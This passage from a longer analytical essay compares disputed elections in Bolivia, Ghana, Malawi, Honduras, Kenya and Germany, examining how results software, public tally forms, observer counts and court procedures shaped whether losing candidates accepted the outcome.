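Other evidence against the tribunal does not depend on the timing of votes. The OAS also alleged that officials had used a hidden server, according to DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019). The OAS observers' *Bolivia General Elections Final Report 2019* quotes the audit's conclusion that the irregularities made it impossible to be certain of Morales's margin. The EU experts' limited study of the official results found 45 polling stations with 100% turnout. It also found stations where officials had added votes for Morales's party during collation, and many forms that the law required officials to annul, none of which they annulled. Morales cleared the ten-point threshold by 0.57 points, which is roughly equal to the votes cast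 at 200 average polling stations out of 34,555.

Idrobo and colleagues argue that fraud is unnecessary to explain the late shift, and theirs is the stronger argument on that point. They do not claim that the election was honest. Separately, the irregularities in the official count leave real doubt about whether Morales deserved to avoid a run-off. When Bolivia voted again in October 2020, his former economy minister won in the first round with 55.1%, which shows how much support the party had but does not settle what happened in 2019.

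Bolivia's electoral tribunal published its first figure quickly, which made matters worse because the figure gave Mesa's supporters reason to expect a run-off and the tribunal then stopped publishing updates. The EU experts recommended publishing preliminary results from the very beginning until they were nearly complete. With such updates, viewers could have watched Morales's lead grow through the evening. But much of the opposition had rejected a Morales victory in advance, so better publication might not have won them over.

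Bolivian law also set a short deadline for disputes, which left losers little chance to challenge results. Only party agents could challenge a polling station's result, and they had to object at the station and take the complaint to a regional tribunal within 48 hours. Many irregularities came to light after that, and the law did not allow recounts, so there were few formal challenges. Malawi's courts took until 2020 to annul the 2019 presidential election, but the losers got a ruling and a new vote.

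### What the losers relied on in Ghana and Malawi

Ghana voted on 7 December 2024. The governing party's candidate, Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia, conceded to former president John Mahama the next day, before the Electoral Commission declared the result on 9 December with figures from 267 of the 276 constituencies. In his concession speech, quoted in JURIST's *Ghana dispatch* (2024), Bawumia cited "data from our own internal collation" and said that the seats still in doubt would not change the outcome. Mahama's party had already announced that its own collation showed a massive victory, according to Ghana News Agency's *Ghana General Election 2024* (2024).

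Bawumia therefore had a fast result from his own party. Because people working for him had added up the votes, he did not need to trust the commission's computers or wait for its declaration. He would not have been in the same position if the commission had published a total just as quickly but had not given parties the means to calculate their own.

The official delay still caused problems, even though the concession had settled who would be president. International IDEA (2024) reports that parties urged supporters to gather at collation centres, which held up the results, and that security forces used tear gas after reports of looting and vandalism. Commonwealth observers also found that late results from some constituencies had caused uncertainty and speculation (*Commonwealth report on Ghana's 2024 elections highlights orderly process*).

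Malawi was much slower. It voted on 16 September 2025, and the commission declared the result eight days later, within the legal time limit. President Lazarus Chakwera conceded to former president Peter Mutharika less than two hours before the declaration was due (Reuters, *Malawi president concedes election defeat hours before result announcement*, 2025). By then the commission had validated results from 24 of 36 councils (Mail & Guardian, *Malawi's Chakwera concedes defeat in presidential election, pledges peaceful transition*, 2025). Chakwera referred to those official results in his televised address (quoted in Odeny, *Malawian president Lazarus Chakwera concedes defeat*, 2025). He called Mutharika's lead "insurmountable" (allAfrica, *East Africa*, 2025).

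The partial figures overstated Mutharika's final share of the vote. Semafor's *Malawi President Chakwera concedes victory to Peter Mutharika* (2025) put him at about 66% when Chakwera conceded, but he finished with 56.8%. This fall of about nine points was much larger than the late shift in Bolivia, where Morales's lead grew by less than three points. It caused no comparable outcry, presumably because Mutharika stayed far ahead and above the 50% needed to avoid a run-off.

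Chakwera's side probably also knew what independent observers had found. NDI's *Citizen Observation Strengthens Trust and Peaceful Transitions in Malawi's 2025 Elections* describes a parallel vote tabulation by Chisankho Watch, a coalition of Malawian civic groups with 800 observers. Within 24 hours of the polls closing, the coalition projected from its sample a clear first-round win for the opposition. The projection informed private mediation while both main parties were claiming victory and Chakwera's party was asking a court to review the results, a case it later withdrew. NDI, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, helped fund and train the observers, so it has an interest in crediting them. But its account is consistent with the timing, and a candidate who knew that outsiders had a reliable estimate would have had little to gain by disputing the total.

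Trust in the commission may have made the wait easier. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Malawi 2025 Final Report* cites surveys in which 76% of adults trusted the commission and 80% expected the announced result to reflect the votes. The commission's new technology had caused distrust, however. The commission refused opposition parties an independent audit of its systems. It also denied that polling stations would send results electronically, calling the photograph that its devices took of each results form a "selfie", but the devices did send the images. Less than a week before the vote, the High Court stated that only the paper documents counted for the official result. The EU observers judged the collation transparent and credible, despite problems with the electronic transfer of results from some tally centres.

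Both elections were easy cases in one respect, because the losers lost heavily. Mutharika won by more than 20 points, and Mahama's party took about two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Folger's account of why people resent a narrow miss suggests that a slow count would be much harder to accept after a close race, like the one in Honduras in 2025, when the results system had outages. A party's own tally may also be too incomplete to show who won a close race, and a parallel vote tabulation may be too imprecise.

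## Machine reading of tally sheets in Honduras, 2025

The results system for the Honduran presidential election of 30 November 2025 depended on software that read handwriting. Nasry Asfura of the conservative National Party beat Salvador Nasralla of the Liberal Party by 27,026 votes, or 0.7 percentage points. Rixi Moncada of LIBRE, the governing left-wing party, came third with 19%. The electoral council did not declare the result until 24 December, and both losing candidates alleged fraud.

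Of the elections discussed here, Honduras's came closest to having AI help determine the outcome, so it is a good test of premise 2, that automation reduces delay and human discretion. The software read the forms so badly that people had to redo much of its work, and the parties then fought for weeks over who could make the corrections.

### From a handwritten form to a national total

Congress elects the three members of the National Electoral Council, and by political agreement each of the three largest parties gets one seat. The council hired a Colombian company, Grupo ASD, to run the results system. The system had seven steps, as the EU Election Observation Mission's *Honduras 2025 Final Report* describes it:

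1. Polling staff counted the ballots in front of party representatives. The station's secretary wrote the totals by hand on three results forms (also called tally sheets), for president, Congress and mayor.
2. The secretary scanned each form, and character recognition software turned the handwritten figures into data.
3. Staff compared the software's figures with the form and typed in corrections, while a technology operator watched.
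4. The computer sent an image of the form and a file of the figures to central servers, where parties, observers and journalists could see both.
5. Central software tested whether each form's figures added up. It quarantined any form that failed, which kept that form out of the provisional result.
6. Workers at the council compared every image with its data by eye. All three councillors had to approve each correction, and workers were then supposed to check the corrected forms again.
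7. Where a form was missing, or did not add up even on paper, teams nominated by the parties opened the ballot box and recounted the votes.

The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), an American think tank that sent three observers, notes that the final count used the same data as the provisional one. In Bolivia in 2019, the official count did not depend on the fast count. In Honduras, someone had to find and correct the misread figures before the council had a reliable total.

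### How badly the software read

The council rehearsed the system on 9 November with equipment for about 1,453 polling stations. Only about 36% of the expected forms reached the centre, and the software often misread numbers. In *Honduran Parties Negotiate Non-Violent Exit to Elections Won by the Right*, an article for the news site El Faro, Gressier, Ramazzini and Arauz cite two sources who said that all three councillors later received official reports that technicians had dealt with the weaknesses found in a rehearsal.

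On election day, the machine reading of tally sheets did not work properly in any of the polling stations where EU observers watched the transmission. After watching the later visual checks, the observers estimated its accuracy at well below 50%.

With accuracy that low, the software makes a mistake on almost every form. If a form has eight handwritten figures and the software reads each one correctly half the time, the chance that it reads all eight correctly is 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. Even software that was right 95% of the time would read all eight correctly on only two-thirds of forms (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Honduras had 19,167 polling stations, so the software would still misread more than 6,000 presidential forms. In practice the errors would cluster on forms with bad handwriting, so fewer forms would be affected, but someone would still have to check every form to find them.

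Polling staff therefore did most of the reading themselves at the end of a long day, and they missed some of the errors. CEPR found forms in the database with more votes than their polling stations had voters. In two polling stations, EU observers saw figures appear beside the wrong candidates after staff had corrected them. The same fault later appeared in one department's congressional results, where it proved to be a programming error that affected only the display.

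The EU Election Observation Mission recommends *double blind entry* instead. Two clerks type in the figures from the same form without seeing each other's work, and a computer flags any difference for someone to resolve. This needs more typists but no AI. If each clerk mistypes one figure in a hundred, independently, both get the same figure wrong only about once in 10,000 times, and even then they will usually type different wrong numbers. The Honduran system showed staff an answer, and staff had to notice if it was wrong. Bolivia's fast count in 2019 used a version of double entry.

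### Forms that arrived but did not count

Four hours after the polls closed, the council published its first provisional result, based on 34% of the presidential forms. By early morning 57% had apparently arrived. The next day Grupo ASD discovered that its servers had received another 16,708 forms, 3,880 of them presidential, but had lacked the capacity to process them. If the system had handled them correctly, the council could have reported more than 75% of forms on election night, a Honduran record. Instead, the public learned about thousands of forms late, and could not follow what was happening because the results website kept failing. Grupo ASD said the page received about 2.7 million visits each time it went live.

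Staff then retrieved the remaining forms from computers and election kits. By 14 December nearly all of them were on the servers, but the software had set aside 2,792 presidential forms because their figures did not add up. The provisional result therefore covered only 85.2% of polling stations.

Character recognition did not cause all of these cases. CEPR reports that the council later took 691 forms out of the recount because an external audit had concluded that workers could correct them through the ordinary check by eye. That suggests the data was wrong but the paper was usable in about a quarter of the quarantined cases. Most of the others probably had mistakes on the paper itself, which neither better software nor double entry would have fixed. EU observers saw secretaries struggle to fill in the forms at six of the 45 counts they watched.

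### Could the disputed forms have changed the winner?

According to CEPR, an average of just over 200 people voted at each station, so we can estimate how many votes the disputed forms held. Dividing the lead Nasralla had to overcome by that estimate gives the *net lead* he needed on those forms, meaning his share of the vote minus Asfura's.

| Forms in question | Approximate votes | Lead to overcome | Net lead Nasralla needed |
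|---|---|---|---|
| 2,792 quarantined forms, using the final margin | 558,400 | 27,026 | 4.8 points |
| The same forms, using Asfura's lead before the recount | 558,400 | More than 40,000 | More than 7 points |
| 347 forms never tabulated | 69,400 | 27,026 | 38.9 points |

A five-point lead is not unusual. At a station with 200 voters, it gives Nasralla ten more votes than Asfura. The council therefore could not responsibly have declared a winner without dealing with the quarantined forms.

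The second row is the fairer test, however, because the final margin already includes most of those forms. Asfura led by more than 40,000 votes on 9 December, according to La Nación's *Elecciones en Honduras*, and by 40.54% to Nasralla's 39.19% when the recount began on 18 December (EFE, 2025). His lead then shrank by at least 13,000 votes before the declaration. The earlier figures had apparently overstated it, as Nasralla suspected, but Nasralla gained only about a third of what he needed. That gain probably came partly from the recount and partly from corrections to other forms.

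The 347 missing forms were much less of a threat to the result. Recount teams did not get to 333 of them, and the other 14 had disappeared. If Moncada won 38 votes at each of these stations, in line with her national share, Nasralla would have needed about 120 votes to Asfura's 42 to win. CEPR counted about 395 forms still pending when the council voted to declare the result, which would lower the required lead to about 34 points. Such a lead is plausible only if nearly all the missing forms came from Nasralla's strongholds. The worry is reasonable, because EU observers reported that recount staff from different parties had colluded to enter zeros for some stations without counting the ballots, which cancelled those votes. But the staff would have had to pick Nasralla's best stations almost every time.

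### How wrong data became evidence of fraud

Asfura overtook Nasralla early on 4 December, the second change of leader in a count in which the margin stayed within about a point throughout. Nasralla said the screen had gone blank at 3:24 a.m. and that "an algorithm changed the data", according to Reuters' *Honduran centrist candidate calls foul on vote data after Trump-backed Asfura* (2025). He claimed it had given his 1,081,000 votes to Asfura and Asfura's 1,073,000 to him. No evidence for this emerged, but it was easy to believe because the website had failed repeatedly and the software was getting numbers wrong.

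Until 22 December, the candidates had only the original data files, which still contained many misread figures. The EU Election Observation Mission found that people mistook these files for the council's final results and accused the council of fraud. Parties also filed formal complaints based on the files, often objecting that the database showed fewer votes for them than their own copies of the tally sheets did. Many of these parties had found real errors, but a misreading can hurt any candidate, and a party looking for proof of fraud has little reason to list the errors that helped it.

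The legal deadlines made this worse, because the losers had to challenge the result using figures that the council had not yet corrected. Parties had ten days after the election to request a recount, and the council extended the deadline by 72 hours, to about 13 December. Workers did not finish correcting the presidential data until 23 December. Nasralla later brought three appeals before the electoral tribunal, which rejected them because they were late or broke procedural rules, without examining the figures.

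LIBRE relied on a different set of mismatches, between the forms and the fingerprint system that polling stations used to identify voters. Its councillor, Marlon Ochoa, and the government said that about 14,000 forms showed a different number of voters from the fingerprint system. The differences came to 982,142 votes, about 36 times the winning margin. But a missing fingerprint is weak evidence of a false vote. In a large observer sample, 39% of stations had trouble reading fingerprints, and the council had told staff to take out the devices' SIM cards if poor connections held up voting. CEPR also found that the forms consistently showed more voters than the fingerprint records did, but noted that staff seemed to have legitimate reasons for bypassing the machines.

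The president of Congress, a LIBRE politician, appointed a commission that went further. According to the Congreso Nacional de Honduras' *Informe*, an external auditor complained that the supplier had not provided an independent test environment and had refused to let the auditor try to break into the live system. The commission also claimed that nobody could certify that the supplier had deleted all the test data before the vote. The account is partisan, but the complaints would be serious if accurate. They would matter most if there were no other way to check the system's output, but in Honduras parties and observers could compare the data with images of the forms, and the parties also had paper copies.

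### Why observers accepted the result

The three main parties received copies of the presidential form in more than 95% of the stations that a coalition of Honduran civic groups observed, according to Observadores Electorales por Honduras' *Informe Preliminar* (2025). The coalition ran the parallel vote tabulation, with observers at a random sample of 986 stations. In its statement of 2 December, the coalition gave no vote shares, described the provisional result as very close and asked candidates not to declare victory.

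That caution was sensible, because a sample of this size could not settle the contest between Asfura and Nasralla. If the gap between them at any one station typically differed from the national figure by 20 points, the margin of error for the gap would be about 1.96 × 20 ÷ √986, or 1.2 points, wider than the 0.7 points that separated them. The tabulation could still show that LIBRE had lost heavily and that nobody had changed the totals on a large scale.

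The National Anticorruption Council, a Honduran civic organisation, carried out a second independent count, covering nearly all the forms. The EU Election Observation Mission found that the official result fully matched both independent counts, and concluded that the many failures had not damaged the integrity of the tabulated results. Its observers had also watched workers check the forms by eye from 9 to 13 December. Some errors remained because the electoral council ran out of time for the second check, and the mission cited three polling stations in the presidential race as examples. The mission's conclusion therefore applies to the national result, not to every form.

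CEPR was more guarded. Its economist David Rosnick, who had found the sorting mistake in the OAS's work on Bolivia, helped to analyse the presidential results. CEPR ran thousands of Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation with random variation to show the range of plausible results, and found no evidence to support the claims of fraud. But it could not verify all the reported irregularities, find out how many the council had corrected, or estimate their effect on the final result, because that would have needed far more resources and data it did not have. CEPR also criticised the council for declaring a winner before finishing the recount, which suggests it was not trying to defend the outcome.

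The independent evidence did not reach all the losing candidates in the same way. The day after the vote, members of an observer network met Asfura and Nasralla separately at the offices of the country's main business association to show them a report that validated the results. Moncada did not attend, and one of the organisers told Gressier and colleagues that he did not think anyone had invited her. The business association had taken part in the observation, so a LIBRE supporter could reasonably have wondered how neutral the exercise was. Nasralla still alleged fraud three days after his meeting with the observers.

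### Safeguards that parties added out of distrust

Honduran parties had reasons to distrust one another. In 2017 the electoral tribunal declared the sitting president re-elected after a disputed count. The Organization of American States called for a new election, but the result stood. The share of Hondurans who expressed high trust in elections then fell to 22%, according to *La protección de los procesos electorales en Honduras*, a case study for International IDEA (Rodríguez Balmaceda 2026). Among members of Congress, trust in the electoral authority fell from 96.7% in the 2010–2014 term to 22.1% in the 2022–2026 term.

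The parties responded by adding safeguards. Polling staff signed and stamped ballots, recorded voters both on paper and by fingerprint, and stamped each ballot again during the count. The council also bought satellite connections and GPS trackers for election materials. The EU Election Observation Mission found that much of this technology did not suit the primary schools where most people voted. Fewer than half of the roughly 1,800 satellite units worked effectively, and the extra stamping and signing slowed voting. Failed safeguards also left discrepancies, such as the missing fingerprints, that losing parties could present as evidence of fraud.

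The rule that all three councillors had to agree to corrections had the same origin. In June 2025 the National and Liberal councillors approved a design that let workers at the centre correct the software's figures by hand. Ochoa objected that this could allow someone to manipulate the results, then refused to attend meetings, which stopped the council's work for four weeks. On 4 August the three agreed that workers would check every form by eye but could change nothing without unanimous approval. The council adopted the detailed rules only on the night before the vote, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2025).

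Ochoa had good reason to worry, because anyone who can overwrite the data can steal votes. But a veto over corrections works only if no party benefits from leaving errors in place, and by December LIBRE was 21 points behind. The EU observers concluded that Ochoa blocked the corrections for more than a week. He replied that before his team could approve a change, it needed an image of the form, a clear description of the error and the proposed correction. The other two councillors ended the deadlock around 20 December by voting to let a majority approve corrections.

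This is strong evidence against premise 2. A polling-station secretary writes down the count in front of rival parties, who get copies. The software's errors led to a second round of decisions about what the form recorded, and the parties gave three politicians control of that round.

### The margin, the United States and sabotage

Software caused only part of the delay, as the dates show.

| Dates in December 2025 | What stopped or slowed | Main cause |
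|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | Checking forms by eye | Software errors |
| 13–22 | Correcting misread figures | The unanimity rule and LIBRE's use of it |
| 14–18 | Starting the recount | Protests by Liberal recount staff, with LIBRE supporters outside |
| 18–24 | Finishing the recount | Obstruction by LIBRE and Liberal recount staff |

The council had expected each station's recount to take 45 minutes, but obstruction stretched it to 12 hours. At the planned pace, 150 teams could have recounted about 2,100 stations in less than 11 hours. Only about 90 teams usually worked, and they had not finished after six days. Partisan sabotage was therefore probably the largest cause of the delay. But the sabotage depended on the earlier failures, because accurate data would have left far fewer forms to dispute.

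A wide margin would have made most of these problems unimportant. Several prominent LIBRE politicians, including one of the party's founders, accepted defeat within days, and Gressier and colleagues attribute the split in the party to how far behind Moncada was. As Folger's account predicts, the fiercest local dispute was over a narrow defeat. LIBRE's candidate for mayor of Tegucigalpa, the capital, lost by fewer than 900 votes while at least 435 forms awaited review. The margin does not explain everything, though, because LIBRE's national leaders rejected a loss of 21 points.

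American interference gave them another reason. President Donald Trump endorsed Asfura four days before the vote, threatened to cut funding if Hondurans chose someone else, and pardoned a former National Party president whom an American court had convicted of drug trafficking. The day after the vote, while the website was failing, he wrote that Honduras seemed to be trying to change the result and that there would be "hell to pay". On 19 December his government restricted visas for Ochoa and for LIBRE's member of the electoral tribunal. These actions may have changed votes, which an accurate count could not fix, and they allowed LIBRE to reject the election even if the forms were correct.

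The software alone would probably not have caused the crisis. Honduras had a similar crisis in 2017, and Moncada announced three weeks before the 2025 vote that LIBRE would not recognise the provisional results. But the software gave people who already expected fraud thousands of real errors to cite, and the council had to make corrections that a losing party could block.

### Reforms and official statements in 2026

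On 9 January 2026, LIBRE legislators and a few allies passed a decree ordering a complete recount, in a session that the opposition boycotted as illegitimate. The recount never took place, and Asfura took office on 27 January. In April the National and Liberal parties impeached Ochoa and other election officials for allegedly obstructing the election. LIBRE called the impeachments political persecution. According to *Claves para entender el informe electoral* (García, 2026), Ochoa's two former colleagues on the council presented their own chronology of what had damaged the election. The parties therefore still had no agreed account of the count seven months later.

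The EU mission wants the council to build its own results system and test it long before the next election, instead of relying on an outside company. CEPR recommends that the law set a minimum accuracy for character recognition and require the council to finish any recount it starts. Rodríguez Balmaceda proposes that Congress approve the election budget at least 18 months ahead so that it cannot use the money as leverage.

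The council's new president, Aixa Zelaya, said in November that Hondurans did not yet trust the system enough for electronic voting. She said they lacked confidence even though every party had staff at the polling table and officials could reopen the ballot boxes, according to Lopez (2026), in *CNE advierte que primero debe recuperarse la confianza ciudadana*. She suggested studying a system in which voters mark paper ballots and machines count them. This would remove the handwritten totals that secretaries got wrong and software misread, and keep the ballots for a manual check. But she also asked how far voters would trust the machines.

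Reformers have submitted about 90 proposals, and Congress wants to pass a first package before its recess on 20 December 2026. The package does not include a runoff vote, according to The Rio Times' *Honduras Reform Plan Leaves Out Runoff Vote* (2026). If the law had required a runoff when no candidate won a majority, Asfura and Nasralla would both have advanced to a second round, regardless of which of them led by 27,026 votes, though that round might have been just as close.

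## Whether losers can check and challenge a result: Kenya and Malawi

Parties could largely verify the 2025 Honduran count by comparing the data with images of the forms, but they could hardly contest it, because the electoral tribunal rejected Nasralla's appeals without examining the figures.

Conversely, a court can agree to hear a case from people who have no evidence to show, as happened with two German citizens after the 2005 federal election.

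### A check that needs no expertise

Roughly two million Germans voted that year on computers from the Dutch company Nedap, which stored the votes only electronically and showed the totals at the end of the day. Supporters of the machines expected faster results, lower costs, and fewer spoiled votes and counting mistakes. The interior ministry had approved the machines after official tests but refused to release the test reports, saying it had to protect Nedap's company secrets.

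The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled the use of these voting machines unconstitutional. It held that when an election uses voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count "reliably and without special expert knowledge". A public count of paper ballots easily meets this standard, but proof that the machines were accurate would not. Letting specialists inspect the software would not meet it either, since most voters would still have to take the specialists' word.

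The two citizens did not get the new election they wanted. *Lessons on the Use of Technology in Elections* (McDermott, Cox and Roblot, 2022), a study of court cases for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), explains that the German judges had no evidence of manipulation and none that the result would have been different without the machines. But a machine that keeps no paper record is unlikely to leave such evidence. The citizens could prove that nobody could check the count, but not that it was wrong. The judgment also came four years after the election, when the parliament had almost finished its term.

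India's Supreme Court faced a similar complaint in 2013 and kept the machines but ordered the election commission to add printers so that voters could see their choice on paper. Because India had more than a million voting booths, the court let the commission add them gradually.

Kenya, Malawi and Peru vote on paper and count the ballots by hand at the polling station, so a citizen can check the count without expertise. Checking becomes harder when officials transmit the figures and add them up.

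### Missing forms and closed servers in Kenya, 2017

Kenya voted on 8 August 2017. Each polling station had to send the election commission its figures and a scanned image of its results form. Kenya developed this system in response to the violence that followed the 2007 election, so that the public could watch the results come in. On 11 August the commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won with 54% of the vote, over nine points ahead of Raila Odinga.

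The commission did not yet have all the polling station forms. Many stations had no adequate mobile network, and the commission was slow to say that it could not transmit results from those areas or explain what it would do instead. Some of the forms it did have lacked security features, stamps or signatures. For many stations, the public could therefore see a figure on a screen but not the form meant to support it.

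Few outsiders understood the system. Passanti and Pommerolle (2022), who did fieldwork in Nairobi around the election, found in *The (un)making of electoral transparency through technology* that the commission depended entirely on its French supplier, Safran Morpho. The company gave no interviews to journalists or researchers and had no arrangement to pass on its knowledge. Before the vote, the commission and the supplier held public demonstrations that made selected parts of the system look simple. A week before the vote, Chris Msando, the commission's head of technology, was murdered. The crime remained unexplained, and rumours linked it to his access to the results servers.

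Odinga went to the Supreme Court, alleging that hackers had altered the results. Courts normally presume that an official result is valid unless the challenger proves otherwise. This burden of proof is hard to meet when the other side controls the evidence. The judges first required Odinga to show serious irregularities. Once they thought he had, they shifted the burden to the commission, which had to prove that it had followed the law.

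The court also ordered the commission to give Odinga's side access to its servers and the logs of who did what on them. The commission gave only partial access and no explanation that satisfied the judges. They wrote that they "had no choice" but to accept Odinga's claim that either intruders had compromised the data or the commission had done so itself, intentionally or not.

The judges decided that when evidence is missing, the party that withheld it should lose. Without such a rule, a commission with something to hide would do better to refuse access than to grant it. The judges did not find that anyone had hacked the election.

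On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two, because the irregularities had made the result impossible to verify. The majority accepted that no election is perfect, but asked how the court could "close its eyes" when the commission did not follow the transmission system that parliament had prescribed to make results verifiable.

### Should a court annul a result that may be right?

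Justice Njoki Ndung'u argued in dissent that a failure of technology could not override votes recorded on paper. About 11,000 polling stations were outside 3G and 4G coverage, and Odinga's side wanted the court to exclude their results. In Ndung'u's view, excluding them would have taken away the votes of people who had done nothing wrong.

Independent evidence also suggested that the result was roughly right. Kenya's main domestic observer group had run a parallel vote tabulation, which put Kenyatta at about 54%. Many countries, including the United States, Canada and all members of the Council of Europe, annul an election only if the irregularities could have changed who won. Under that rule, Kenyatta's victory would probably have stood.

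The dissent is persuasive about the transmission failures, because a form records the same votes whether it is delivered by road or sent by phone. It is less persuasive about the servers, since a court cannot decide whether irregularities changed the outcome if the commission withholds the records that would show it. McDermott and colleagues cite earlier IFES work suggesting that the better challengers' tools for obtaining evidence are, the more strongly courts should presume an official result valid. The European Court of Human Rights took a related position in a case from Azerbaijan, holding that courts should investigate further when a candidate's evidence raises real doubt but is not enough to decide the case.

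### The boycott of the repeat election

The court gave the commission 60 days to hold a new election but no detailed instructions for improving the transmission of results. Odinga demanded changes to the commission and its suppliers, and withdrew when he did not get them. Turnout fell from nearly 80% in the first election to 38% in the new one on 26 October, and Kenyatta won 98% of the votes.

The annulment therefore persuaded Odinga's side that the court was independent, but not that the next result would be honest. It also made Kenyatta a losing party. He said he respected the ruling, but within a day he was calling the judges crooks. In November the Supreme Court upheld the repeat election. In January 2018 Odinga swore himself in as "the people's president". The dispute ended two months later, when he and Kenyatta made a political deal.

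Some of this was probably unavoidable. According to McDermott and colleagues, the commission changed some procedures but could not legally or technically make all the changes the judgment implied within 60 days, partly because Kenyan law sets long timetables for buying equipment and consulting the public. The same people had to use much the same system, and the opposition had just proved in court that the commission would not open that system to inspection. A repeat election can correct counting mistakes, but it does little to reduce distrust of the people in charge.

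### The public portal in Kenya, 2022

The commission prepared differently for the 2022 election, publishing an audit of the voter register, testing its technology in public and training jointly with the judiciary. Most importantly, it put scanned results forms from the polling stations on a public website. Anyone could download them, compare them with party agents' copies and add up the results, and Kenyan newsrooms began to do so.

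On 15 August the commission's chair declared that William Ruto, the deputy president, had beaten Odinga by 50.49% to 48.85%, or about 233,000 votes. Four of the seven commissioners refused to support the result and called the last stage of the process opaque. The next day they pointed out that the published percentages added up to 100.01%, and said the extra 0.01% represented about 142,000 votes.

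With 14.2 million valid votes, 0.01% is about 1,400 votes, and the excess came from rounding four candidates' percentages to two decimal places. Simple arithmetic was enough to find the mistake. The commissioners' complaint that the chair had shut them out of the final stage was more serious, but it was about authority within the commission, and they did not identify any forms with wrong figures.

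Odinga and others went to the Supreme Court again, alleging hacking, foreign interference and manipulation of the transmission system. This time the court ordered an audit with supervised access to the servers, and its registrar reported finding no security breaches. The judges also found no significant difference between the forms on the website and the paper originals. Because the evidence was open and the commission had explained itself clearly, they left the burden of proof with the petitioners, who did not meet it. On 5 September the court unanimously upheld Ruto's victory.

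Odinga said that day that he respected the court's opinion but vehemently disagreed with its decision. Al Gore took a similar position in 2000, but he also said explicitly that he accepted the US Supreme Court's decision. Ruto took office without a rival ceremony. But in January 2023 Odinga said he did not recognise the government, citing figures he attributed to a whistleblower in the commission. From March he led street protests over the cost of living and the election, and demanded, among other things, that the commission open its servers.

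| | August 2017 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning margin | More than 9 points | 1.6 points |
| Polling station forms | Some late or missing when the commission declared the result | Images on a public website |
| Servers | Commission gave only part of the access that the court ordered | Supervised access, with no breach found |
| Burden of proof | Shifted to the commission | Stayed with the petitioners |
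| Commissioners | No public split at the declaration | Four of seven disowned the result |
| Ruling | Annulled, four votes to two | Upheld unanimously |
| Odinga's response | Welcomed the ruling, then boycotted the new vote | Respected the ruling while disagreeing, then rejected the government within five months |

The immediate response was calmer in 2022, even though the margin was much smaller and most of the commissioners had sided with the loser. Folger's account of why a near miss hurts predicts a more bitter dispute under those conditions, so the calmer response suggests that the public forms and open servers helped.

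Other differences between the two elections also favored acceptance in 2022. In 2017 Odinga was running against the sitting president. In 2022 that president, Kenyatta, supported him, so Odinga's followers could not easily claim that the head of state had stolen the election for someone else. The Supreme Court had also shown in 2017 that it would rule against a president, which must have made its 2022 decision harder to dismiss. Two elections are too few to show how much the portal contributed, and the acceptance that followed the 2022 ruling lasted less than half a year.

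### Altered forms in Malawi, 2019

In May 2019, Malawi's election commission declared that President Peter Mutharika had narrowly won re-election, ahead of Lazarus Chakwera and Saulos Chilima. The two losing candidates challenged the result in the High Court. Some of the paper results forms had alterations in correction fluid, others lacked signatures, and the logbooks had gaps.

The petitioners also alleged that someone had deleted data from the electronic results system and that an unknown user had rigged totals at the national centre. The judges found no proof of either, and the commission produced records for all 5,002 polling stations. But several staff had shared default accounts with known passwords. When people share an account, the log records each change but not which of them made it. The judges held that this sharing "detracted from the quality and reliability" of the system and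 gave a reason to question the national result.

As in Kenya, the Malawian court shifted the burden of proof once the petitioners had made a plausible case. But in Malawi the court and the petitioners had satisfactory access to the evidence and could compare different copies of the forms. The judges criticised the commission for not calling its own commissioners as witnesses, because the commissioners were legally responsible for verifying the results and using software did not remove that responsibility.

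In February 2020 the court annulled the election and ordered a new one within 150 days, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Chakwera, now with Chilima as his running mate, won the new vote in June with about 59%. Mutharika complained that the rerun was badly flawed, but gave up the presidency.

Malawi's rerun succeeded where Kenya's had failed, in that all the main candidates took part and the loser left office. Malawi had replaced the head of its election commission before the new vote, while in Kenya Odinga had not obtained the changes he demanded. Malawi's opposition alliance also made a difference. Its candidates had together won well over half the votes in 2019, so they had good reason to expect to win and no reason to boycott. Kenya's opposition had no such advantage in 2017.

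### Fourteen days or eight months

Kenya's constitution gives the Supreme Court 14 days to decide a presidential petition. Malawi's law set no limit, and the High Court took about eight months.

If one clerk needs a minute to compare two copies of a results form, checking Malawi's 5,002 presidential forms would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Kenya had roughly 40,000 polling stations in 2017, so the same check would take about 670 hours, twice the number of hours in 14 days. Several clerks could share the work, and nobody needs to examine forms that all sides agree on. Server logs are much harder to check, because an expert may need weeks to work out what a single irregularity means.

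Kenya's two-week deadline limited what the judges could hear. In 2022 they admitted three technology experts as neutral advisers but did not let them speak in court, partly because there was no time. The court recommended a longer deadline after both the 2017 and 2022 cases. A short deadline helps an honest winner, but it also means a dishonest winner has to withhold evidence for only two weeks.

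Malawi's slower procedure let the court examine the evidence properly, but Mutharika governed for more than a year before the courts annulled his election. During that time, opponents repeatedly protested against the commission. The German ruling took even longer and left the 2005 election result in place.

Publishing evidence before a dispute starts can reduce the need for this trade-off. Kenya's judges had 14 days in both 2017 and 2022, but in 2022 the forms were already public and the judges had trained with the commission, so they spent less of that time finding out what had happened. Another country with well-kept public forms could probably set a deadline of a month or two without either harm becoming severe.

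### Evidence that only experts can read

A deadline matters less to a losing candidate who cannot get the evidence. When Honduras's results system crashed during the 2017 count, the Organization of American States sent a technology expert to examine it. The authorities had not preserved forensic evidence, and someone had altered part of it by installing software on new servers. The expert could do only a limited audit but found that unknown people had entered 464 results forms by a non-standard method, and that the supplier could access the servers remotely without the electoral authority's control. The opposition parties could not support their allegations about the system with paper evidence or the system's own records, and the tribunal dismissed their cases.

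McDermott and colleagues point out that the two sides are unequal. A challenger needs agents across the country and costly specialists, while the people who know the system best work for the commission or its supplier, both of which may be parties to the case. They suggest that courts appoint their own independent expert, which would help candidates with little money. But that expert would still need access to the system and the public's trust.

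People who challenge a result as experts can also be wrong. In Antrim County, Michigan, the first unofficial results of the 2020 American election were off by several thousand votes because officials had made mistakes after late changes to the ballot design. They corrected the figures, and a hand count of the county's paper ballots confirmed the presidential result. Meanwhile, a self-described cybersecurity expert, who claimed no knowledge of election technology, reported that the supplier had designed its machines to create fraud. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, examined the same incident and found that the report contained many false and unsupported statements.

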